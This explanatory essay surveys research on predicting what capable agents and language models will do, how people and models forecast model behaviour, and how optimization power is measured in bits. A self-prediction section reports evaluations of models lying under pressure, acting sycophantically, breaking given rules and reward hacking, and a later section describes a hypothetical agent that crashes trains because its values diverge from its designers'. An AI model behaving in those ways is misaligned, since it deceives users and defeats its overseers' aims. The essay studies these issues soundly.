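Fu and colleagues also tested how few tokens account for the difference in ability between the two models. The small model wrote the solution, and the large model supplied a token only where the small model's choice would have changed the reasoning. On 17 AIME problems that the large model could solve, the pair solved 16, with the large model supplying 3% of the tokens. Scoring the small model token by token makes it look like a good predictor partly because each forecast starts from the large model's own text, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later forecasts.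 Someone forecasting the large model's final answer doesn't get these corrections.

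## Forecasting what a language model will decide

People who rely on a language model usually want to predict its final decision, such as whether it will recommend a medical test, rather than its next token. When the decision is yes or no, a predictor that gives each option a 50% probability has exactly 1 bit of surprise, however capable the model is. The question is how far below 1 bit a better-informed predictor can get.

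### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The medical cases were patients from a US health survey who might have chronic kidney disease. The social cases were partial transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The scientific cases were descriptions of survey experiments, and for each the models had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

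Three questions asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision. One asked only whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. Four offered a bet that won r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, and four said that a missed case was r times as bad as a needless test. In both sets, the values of r were 19, 9, 4 and 2. Anyone who maximises the expected payoff should accept the bet when the probability exceeds 1/(r + 1), so a bet that wins 4 points is the same problem as a threshold of 20%.

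Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. They read it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision j,

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)]. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ set the value of z at which the model switches from no to yes, and βⱼ sets how sharply it switches. Suppose the switch is at 20%. With β = 5, the model says yes 94% of the time when z is 0.3 and 2% of the time when z is 0.1. With β = 0.5, the figures are 57% and 40%, so even somebody who knows z can barely predict the decision.

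They fitted these parameters separately for each model and domain, then tested them on the 20% of cases they had set aside. In each case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, on which guessing scores 0.5. For a yes-or-no decision, each case with a yes is paired with each case with a no, and concordance is the share of these pairs in which the predictor gave the yes case the higher probability.

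For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers (R²). Predictability broadly rose with capability across the nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and the less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible formula made almost no difference. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

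The weaker models also responded to the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, while the strongest model showed little of this effect. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two domains and applied it to the third, its predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but got worse for the weaker ones.

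### Why the stronger models were easier to predict

The experiment measures how consistent a model's answers are with one another. The predictor didn't have to know anything about kidneys because it had the model's own answers, and a model that has just put the risk at 30% will probably screen the patient when told to screen above 20%. Similarly, a club player could predict Kasparov's moves very well if Kasparov first had to score every legal move. The results are the opposite of what we would expect if surprise rose with capability, and the experiment is close to a clean test of that idea because the method of prediction stayed the same while the agents became stronger. But it does not test whether a weaker predictor could have worked out the 30% from the patient's record.

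Randomness probably explains part of the difference too. The weaker models' decisions depended only loosely on the hidden number. If a model really behaves as in the example with β = 0.5, each decision has almost 1 bit of entropy. Concordance drops whether the cause is entropy or excess surprise, so the stronger models may simply have been less random. (Smolin and Wilder also dropped every case in which they couldn't read all 16 answers, which removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.)

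Even a fairly capable model's estimate can depend on the particular reasoning it produces. In a further experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then gave five separate probability estimates after each piece. About half the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. A model's answers were generally easier to predict from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. An observer who knows a model well may therefore still need to see its reasoning in the current conversation to predict its answers.

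Each of these was a single decision between two options. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a hidden degree of belief would predict behaviour in other kinds of task.

### What past behaviour reveals about a changed environment

The predictor in those experiments always had some of the model's answers about the new case. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can conclude about an agent that moves to an environment where nobody has yet seen it act. They assume that the agent chooses the decision that is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this internal model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. They call such an agent "grounded".

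Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and it has two levels. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. All of these patients recover with treatment 1 and half of them with treatment 0. Among the other patients, a third recover with either treatment. Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. Two internal models that match all the original data can disagree about what happens next:

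| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Internal model B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The disagreement is about how the 60% of patients who were never at level 1 would respond if a drug put them there, which the data don't show. Treatment 1 cures at least the 40% who were already at level 1 and might cure everyone, so its recovery rate is between 40% and 100%. By the same reasoning, the rate for treatment 0 is between 20% and 80%. The ranges overlap, so an observer cannot rule out either choice.

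Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every internal model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two options, these come to the same thing. If the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

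P_d(z, recovery) > P_d*(z, recovery) + 1 − P_d*(z)

where z is the level at which the drug fixes blood pressure. The left side is the lowest possible recovery rate for d, and the right side is the highest possible for d*. If 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates, the ranges would have been 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0. The AI would then certainly choose treatment 1.

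How much an observer can predict depends on how familiar the new conditions are. Watching a grounded agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of data from the original environment lets the observer rule out any decision.

In this example, the AI makes no mistakes, and the observer fails to predict it for lack of information rather than lack of skill. The AI's competence helps the observer, who can eliminate options by assuming that the AI would never choose a worse one. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that notices only differences in value above some amount λ. The observer can then rule out a decision only if an alternative is better by more than λ, so a less discerning agent is harder to predict. Smolin and Wilder's results go in the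 same direction.

The observer must also know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy. The guaranteed minimum for treatment 1's advantage then drops from −0.40 to −0.64. If the observer knows of no connection between the agent's goal and the one the observer has in mind, the data don't rule out any value for this advantage.

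### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

People who use a language model rarely have data like these. They see a few answers and guess how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate.

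For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. BERT, a small language model, learned to distinguish the pairs that did change people's estimates from those that didn't, with a concordance of 0.81. It also predicted that people would react more often to a wrong answer than to a right one. Seeing a model fail an easy question lowers people's expectations of it on a hard one, but seeing it succeed hardly changes them.

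These habits of generalizing from one answer to others work for human experts but can mislead people about a language model. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic problem wrong. The model also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

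Vafa and colleagues then used BERT in place of people to test whether such expectations fit some models better than others. If b is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each question is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α is the weight on the model's errors. They divided the average by the highest score possible. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models, at 0.569, so people's expectations fitted the strongest model best. With α = 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first with 0.392.

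The reversal is only weak evidence that strong models make people overconfident, because the effect is tiny. At α = 99, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, only one or two percentage points more than they gave Alpaca's. The researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

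People have trouble predicting what a model will choose, as distinct from whether it will be right, even when the decisions require no special skill. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic decisions, such as whether to take a larger payment later or how much to share, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for getting close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen.

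The researchers describe a person's forecast as

average human choice + ρ · (own choice − average human choice) + r · (GPT-4o's choice − average human choice)

An accurate forecaster would have ρ = 0 and r = 1, and the data ruled out both values. People who had used AI more did not predict any better. Participants in a parallel experiment projected their own preferences onto other humans about as strongly but predicted those humans much more accurately, presumably because other humans are more like them than a language model is.

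These problems have no correct answer, so the errors cannot come from GPT-4o being more skilled. They come from its being unfamiliar.

### Whether explanations help the predictor

A model can also explain itself, and simulatability tests measure how much this helps a predictor. The predictor, called a simulator, forecasts the model's outputs on new inputs with and without explanations of its behaviour, and the improvement in its forecasts shows how useful the explanations are. Early studies used people as simulators. Many recent ones use language models because they are cheaper, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

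*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every model tested gave explanations of its own answers that helped other models predict it. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of capability, larger models did not consistently explain themselves better. Earlier studies found positive, negative and mixed effects of size.

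A high simulatability score doesn't prove that the simulator used the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had four language models simulate text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by occupation. They chose test examples so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would agree with it 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw the task description and class names, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, agreed with it more than 70% of the time.

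To reach 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solved the classification problem themselves, and that a good part of their success came from making the same errors as the classifier. Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four simulators, most clearly on hard tasks such as telling annoyance from anger. Scores generally fell when the researchers explicitly told the simulator to imitate the classifier.

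Hiding the names of the classes forces the simulator to learn what "Class_1" means from the classifier's behaviour, but Poché and colleagues showed that this remedy creates a different shortcut. They added a useless explanation that named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every genuine concept-based explanation method because it revealed which class each label stood for. They recommend including such an explanation as a check, and testing on more of the classifier's errors, since an error reveals more about a particular classifier than a correct answer does.

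### Models predicting themselves

When a model predicts its own behaviour, there is no capability gap between predictor and agent. If that gap were the main source of surprise, self-prediction should be easy. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-prediction on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, discrimination and sycophancy. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. The model then had to predict these rates. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model scored well if it knew where the behaviour was more common.

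| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the test questions | 0.35 |
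| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models had almost no useful knowledge specific to themselves. Averaging several models' answers cancels some random error, which may give the last two rows an advantage. In a fairer comparison, between individual models, a model's predictions from the test questions correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The models seem to have learned what AI assistants are generally like and applied it to themselves.

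Asking about "you" had one clear effect. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection in any subject, and predicted the same of other assistants.

The three most advanced models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the six smaller ones. The difference in correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate advantage remains possible. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its descriptions of the behaviour in that record. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the descriptions partly reflected how the model behaved before it.

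Even a capability gap of zero does not make an agent predictable. A model could predict itself well if somebody ran it many times on the test questions and counted the outcomes, but it doesn't do this when asked for a percentage. Blandfort and Pawar found that similar-looking situations were also a poor guide, since running the model on invented scenarios that resembled the test gave a correlation of only 0.14.

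### Forecasting how well a model will do

Vingean uncertainty implies that a stronger agent's success should be easier to forecast than its actions. The self-prediction study allows a rough comparison, because one of its nine evaluations measured how accurately a model answered questions in each subject. Other models' results predicted this accuracy with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for sycophancy and −0.09 for one test of whether agents broke the rules they had been given. But the highest correlation, 0.89, was for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), which is a measure of conduct rather than success. The forecasts depended on how much the models resembled one another, and the models happened to be similar both in which subjects they did poorly on and in when they exploited scoring flaws.

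Models also misjudge their own chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it, and all of them were overconfident.

A more promising method has one model estimate another's capability from its work. Once several models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses this problem using questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all answered correctly. The researchers showed a judge two correct solutions to the same question, one by an older reference model and one by a newer target model, and asked which came from the more capable model. They wanted to estimate how the target would do on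 harder questions that the judge never saw.

Comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities were already known, served to calibrate the judge. If its preferences follow

log odds of preferring model 1 = k · (capability of model 1 − capability of model 2)

then k can be estimated from the reference models and used to place the target. With k = 1.5, for example, a target that the judge prefers in 75% of comparisons is about 0.73 units more capable than the reference. Across 16 target models, this method had an average squared error of 0.26, or a typical error of about half a unit. Assuming that every target was as capable as the average reference model gave an average squared error of 1.37.

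As the targets became more capable than the reference models, the error showed no statistically significant trend in any of the four domains (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), while the errors of the other methods tested grew. This analysis measured the capability gap between the target and the strongest reference model, not between the target and the judge. The judge was always one of the three strongest reference models, so a target that surpassed them all surpassed the judge by at least as much as it surpassed the strongest one. But the error could follow a different trend when plotted against the gap between the target and the judge.

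The capability gaps were also small. By the study's overall estimates, no target in those 16 was more than 0.9 units ahead of the strongest reference model, and many were behind it. A larger jump came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The five in the study were 0.8 to 1.5 units ahead of the strongest earlier model in mathematics, and the judges underestimated them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

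Hiding the chains of thought from the judge roughly halved the error for the reasoning models, although with five models that could be chance. The judges apparently relied on signs of capability that no longer meant the same thing. These signs can be superficial. In one published example, the judge preferred the stronger model's solution to a physics question because it included a detailed derivation, and overlooked a mistake in it.

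The reasoning models were further ahead of the reference models and also solved problems differently, so researchers cannot tell from them which difference misled the judges. To find out, they would need a target that is far ahead of the reference models but solves problems in the same way.

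## Optimization power, or how improbable the result was

Optimization power measures only the result an agent achieves, such as the arrival at the airport in Yudkowsky's example. It expresses how improbable a result at least that good would have been without the agent, and calculating it doesn't require predicting the agent's actions.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives the method. We rank all possible results by the agent's own preferences, count those at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the total:

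optimization power = −log₂ (number of results at least as good / number of possible results)

With eight possible results, the best scores 3 bits, the second-best −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and the worst zero. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. A result can score highly without being close to the best possible. A Toyota Corolla scores highly because almost every other arrangement of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms is not a vehicle, even though a better vehicle could be made from them.

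Counting treats all results as equally likely and fails when there are infinitely many. The more general version, set out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), weights the results by a baseline distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action:

optimization power of result x = −log₂ (baseline probability of a result at least as good as x)

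A score of 2 bits means that the baseline had one chance in four of doing this well. If an action can lead to several results, its score is the average of their scores. Bits from independent tasks add up, so a one-in-four result (2 bits) and a one-in-eight result (3 bits) together score 5 bits. A machine that solves the same puzzle twice therefore gets twice the score, so a fair comparison of two agents must give both the same number of tasks.

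Biologists use nearly the same formula. Szostak and coworkers introduced functional information, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as a given one. If one RNA sequence in a million binds a molecule at least as strongly as a given sequence does, that sequence has about 20 bits of functional information. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong et al., 2023) proposes it as a general quantity for evolving systems, including sand dunes, whose "function" could be resisting disturbance. The biologist chooses the function, so there is no need to find out what an agent wants.

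### Hard to find, but not necessarily better

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that in such a case the problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of the maximum value, the first bit of optimization gains almost all the value, leaving little for the next hundred bits to add. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it implies that the number of bits is a poor guide to what is at stake.

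The number of bits is also a poor measure of difficulty, at least for anyone who searches intelligently. Another commenter compared subtraction with a hard problem in logic. In subtraction, the agent receives two numbers and has to find what to add to one to get the other. In the logic problem, it receives a long formula and has to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy it, and no fast general method for doing this is known. If each task has one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, a pocket calculator scores 100 bits on subtraction, the same score a much more sophisticated program gets for solving the logic problem.

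Adding bad options also raises the score. Suppose a program's only goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. It scores 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and 66 bits if the limit is twenty, although the task is no harder.

Yudkowsky did not intend the measure to capture effort or impressiveness. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he points out that people give little credit for solutions they would easily find themselves, which is one reason AI systems can look stupid to them even when their results are far better than chance. People also tend to credit Deep Blue's programmers once, for writing the program, although it has to find new good moves in every game.

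Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Evolution can make butterflies, which human engineers cannot, but it needed far more time and material. A critic of the optimization power measure remarked that without some correction for resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Armstrong replied that the score already includes resources indirectly, because a program that is still searching when its time runs out has achieved nothing. But the score then depends on the deadline, so the same exhaustive search gets different scores with ten minutes and with ten years.

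Several recent measures count the cost directly. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define the intelligence of a living system as

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of a random walk / cost to the organism)

If wandering at random takes a million steps to solve a problem and a cell solves it in a hundred, the cell's search efficiency is 4, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, instead compares the number of actions an agent needs in an unfamiliar environment with the number humans need. An AI beats the benchmark when it is at least as efficient as humans on average. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system obtains per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The denominator is a physical quantity, but the ratio has no meaningful finite value for a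 fully reversible computation.

### What would have happened without the agent

The baseline is the most disputed part of the measure. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asked what "in the absence of" the agent should mean. It could mean that the agent's matter is gone, that the matter is there but does nothing, or that the agent never existed. Altair found such an absence easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

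A reader suggested leaving the agent in place but replacing its output with random signals. For an AI that can affect the world only through a network cable, the baseline would make every possible signal equally likely. This separates skill from physical power, so a paralysed person would not score lower just because no signal from the brain can raise an arm. Altair objected that random signals can be very destructive. A car soon hits something if its controls move at random, while an idle car stays where it is, so even parking would look like an achievement against a random baseline. The reader answered that a driver with no intelligence would move the controls at random. The idle and random baselines are both reasonable, but they give different scores for the same drive.

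The score also depends on the agent's surroundings. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we only count possible results, the two tacos can score the same. A baseline that makes tacos rare in deserts corrects this. But as the commenter said, working out how likely a taco is to turn up in each place is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure.

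Another reader worried that optimization would disappear for an observer who understood the agent, since somebody who wrote an algorithm and knows where it will end up isn't surprised by the result. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the measure as how surprised somebody would be assuming no optimizer was present, so the observer's actual surprise doesn't affect it.

The discussion used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks there is a 1/2,048 chance that the room would be tidy without the robot. The robot tidies it and scores −log₂(1/2,048) = 11 bits. Studying the robot's software does not change this score, because the baseline probability is for a room without the robot. If the owner lowers that probability, the score goes up.

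We can remove the owner's beliefs from the example with an experiment that starts from the same messy room each time and runs once with the robot and many times without it. Measuring a chance of 1 in 2,048 takes thousands of runs without the robot, and measuring a score of 40 bits would take more than a trillion. High scores therefore always rely on somebody's model of the baseline.

Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, raised a more basic difficulty. In the airport example, the natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction, which doesn't match what the passenger believes. The passenger expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns, because the driver is competent. To construct the baseline, the passenger has to forget the driver's competence while keeping every other belief the same. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need a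 way of detecting agents, since we can't remove an agent from the picture until we have identified its boundaries. The measure would then let us check agents we have already found, but not find them in the first place.

A commenter replied that people do this kind of deletion all the time, for instance when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. The commenter also suggested avoiding the deletion by comparing what happened with every course the whole system could have taken. Demski agreed that people can do the deletion but doubted that any satisfying mathematical version could avoid detecting the agent first. Demski's own definition of agency depends on whether an observer would adopt the agent's choice after learning it, so the observer's honest beliefs can serve as the baseline.

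*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because it only shows how well a formal model fits the system. If so, a score in bits is meaningful only together with its baseline.

Even with an agreed baseline, a high score doesn't prove that an agent caused the result. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter pointed out that this depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was there, even though the baseline had only one chance in 1,024 of doing so well.

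### Ranking results and weighing them

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, not their strength. Suppose three results have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. Action A always leads to the middle result. Action B leads to the worst result half the time and the best result the other half.

| | Expected utility | Average optimization power |
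|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| Action A | 3.00 | 0.58 bits |
| Action B | 2.00 | 0.79 bits |

Action A scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. Action B scores 0 when it leads to the worst result and −log₂(1/3) = 1.58 bits when it leads to the best, an average of 0.79. The baseline scores 0.72 bits because random processes sometimes get good results too, so a positive score doesn't mean that the agent has improved anything. The measure ranks B first, the baseline second and A last, which is the reverse of their order by expected utility.

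*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to fix this by replacing the share of probability with a share of utility. It measures each result's utility relative to that of the worst result, then takes the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best result scores −log₂(4/7) = 0.81 bits. But the score depends on the worst result even if that result cannot happen. Adding an impossible result with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits. Such additions push the score back towards Yudkowsky's original measure, although *Towards Measures of Optimisation* warns that they can push it towards zero.

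Three months later, the same team set out six conditions for a measure based on utility. The score should change continuously with the probabilities and utilities. It should stay the same when we multiply all utilities by a positive number, or when we add a constant to them, since neither affects the agent's choices. It should be zero when expected utility is the same as under the baseline, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. If a coin flip decides between two actions, the score should be the average of their two scores.

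They proved that any measure meeting all six conditions has the form

(expected utility with the agent − expected utility under the baseline) / unit

where the unit can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. The averaging condition makes every score an average of separate scores for each result. Since these averages must rank actions exactly as expected utility does, a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that they can differ from expected utility only in their zero point and their unit. The condition about unchanged expected utility then fixes the zero point. (The proof has to leave out agents that are indifferent between all results.)

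The choice of unit is still open. One commenter on the first proposal suggested the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, or a scale on which a perfect result scores 1. Both could be useful, but neither measures improbability. The team had hoped to find a quantity that relates to utility as information relates to probability, but concluded that the six conditions mostly yield expected utility.

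The six conditions are open to doubt. One reader imagined somebody who wants money and would earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under the conditions, taking the job shows more optimization than the robbery, although the robbery is harder to carry out. The team replied that we may want to count only useful optimization.

### The least disturbance that does as well

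Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, suggested giving up the averaging condition. We look at every probability distribution over results that has at least the expected utility the agent achieved, and find the one closest to the baseline:

score = smallest KL(baseline ‖ p′) among all p′ with at least the agent's expected utility

An agent gets no credit for unnecessary changes to the world. In the three-result example, Action A raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3. The smallest change in probabilities that achieves the same expected utility moves a sixth of the probability from the worst result to the best. The KL divergence of that change is 0.14 bits, which is Action A's score.

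For an action that lowers expected utility, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to raise the action's own results to the baseline's level. Action B scores −0.02 bits, so Garrabrant's measure ranks A, the baseline and B correctly.

It does not always do so for losses, although the team stated that it does. Suppose the baseline always gives a result worth 1. Action C has a 60% chance of that result and a 40% chance of one worth 0, so its expected utility is 0.6. Action D has a 5% chance of a result worth 10 and a 95% chance of one worth 0, so its expected utility is 0.5. Yet D scores higher than C, at −0.02 bits against −0.06, because a small increase in D's chance of the result worth 10 makes up the loss. We can avoid this by treating losses like gains and measuring the smallest change to the baseline that would make it as bad as the action.

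Garrabrant's measure also gives an infinite score to any agent that makes the best result certain when it was not certain under the baseline, even if all the agent does is turn a coin heads up. If the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped, turning the coin scores 1 bit, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. But the swapped version gives an infinite score to an agent that achieves something that had zero probability under the baseline.

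### Utility as description length

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility with bits in a different way. If the number of possible results is finite, any utility function u can be turned into a probability distribution:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable results, using −log₂ P(x) bits for result x. This length equals a constant minus u(x), so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the result.

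That average is a cross-entropy, which is the sum of two terms. The entropy measures how random the results are, and the KL divergence measures how far their distribution is from the one the agent is aiming for. Wentworth's agent lowers the cross-entropy by changing the world to fit a fixed distribution, whereas a predictor lowers it by changing its forecast to fit the world.

In the three-result example, the code uses 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits for the results worth 0, 3 and 4. Action A needs 1.64 bits and Action B needs 2.64 on average. The difference of 1 bit equals the difference in expected utility. If we double all the utilities, the difference becomes 2 bits, although the agent would make all the same choices. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are only relabelled units of utility.

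A commenter there suggested that the scale could have a meaning after all. Real agents don't always choose the best option, and the scale could express how sharply they favour better options over worse ones. Someone replied by asking where that number would come from.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 treat optimization power as a number the theorist can vary. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's optimization power with a number k. At k = 0, the baseline probabilities of the results are unchanged. As k increases without limit, the probability concentrates on the results the agent values most. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each result's baseline probability by e^(k × value), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

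With eight equally likely results worth 0 to 7, Yudkowsky's score averages 1.09 bits at k = 0. At k = 1, the agent gets the best result 63% of the time and averages 2.52 bits. At k = 10, it almost always gets the best result and scores very close to the maximum of 3 bits. Yudkowsky's score levels off there, while k can keep increasing. But k has the same problem with units as Wentworth's bits, because doubling the values and halving k leaves the agent's behavior unchanged.

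*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter, called optimization pressure, that limits how far an agent can depart from choosing its policies at random. When people can convey only a modest amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, but constraining the agent enough can produce a better outcome than the present state of affairs. Both papers assume a level of optimization and work out its consequences. Anyone measuring a real agent has to infer that level from its behaviour, which requires first specifying the agent's values and the baseline.

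### Using the score to measure a capability gap

Optimization power quantifies the result of the game, which was the only thing that distinguished Kasparov from the frozen version of RYK. The preferences in chess are obvious because both players want to win, but an AI system's preferences may not be.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as its human designers do, but assigns the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. If it causes the crash, and the baseline makes all four settings equally likely, the agent scores 2 bits by its own preferences and zero by its designers'. Someone who scored it by the designers' preferences would conclude that it was incompetent.

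Inferring preferences from behaviour is risky, because almost any behaviour looks impressive if we assume the agent wanted exactly that. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if we assume somebody wanted that particular sequence. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from part of the evidence and testing them on the rest. Assuming an optimizer is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity.

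*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes avoiding the problem by measuring how well an agent achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring energy. We can then compare a machine that wants paperclips with one that wants staples without penalizing either for its goal. But this measure is unfair to agents with unusual goals. An agent that wanted only to shut itself down as soon as possible would score badly, however skilfully it did so.

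To make the score directly relevant to a capability gap, we can use the weaker party as the baseline instead of random behaviour, and calculate how likely that party was to do as well as the stronger one. For example, ignoring draws, a chess player rated 1600 has a 0.32% chance of beating one rated 2600, so that win is worth 8.3 bits relative to the weaker player. The same win is worth 5.0 bits relative to a player rated 2000. When the baseline player is much weaker than the opponent, each further 400-point difference in rating adds about 3.3 bits.

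But these figures describe the gap between the baseline player and the opponent, not between the baseline player and the agent. A win over the 2600-rated player is worth 8.3 bits relative to the 1600-rated player, no matter who wins. If a loss counts as zero bits, an agent rated 2600 averages 4.2 bits per game, one rated 3000 averages 7.6, and one rated 3400 averages 8.2. Any further increase in strength adds less than 0.1 bits. To measure a stronger agent, we need an opponent that it doesn't always beat.

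## How surprising actions relate to improbable results

An agent's actions produce its results, so anyone who assigns probabilities to the actions also implicitly assigns one to the result. This lets us compare bits of surprise with bits of optimization power. The drive to the airport in *Belief in Intelligence* is a simple example if we add numbers.

### Three passengers

Suppose the drive passes ten junctions with three exits each. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes, 59 of them reach the airport, and the driver always takes one of the 59.
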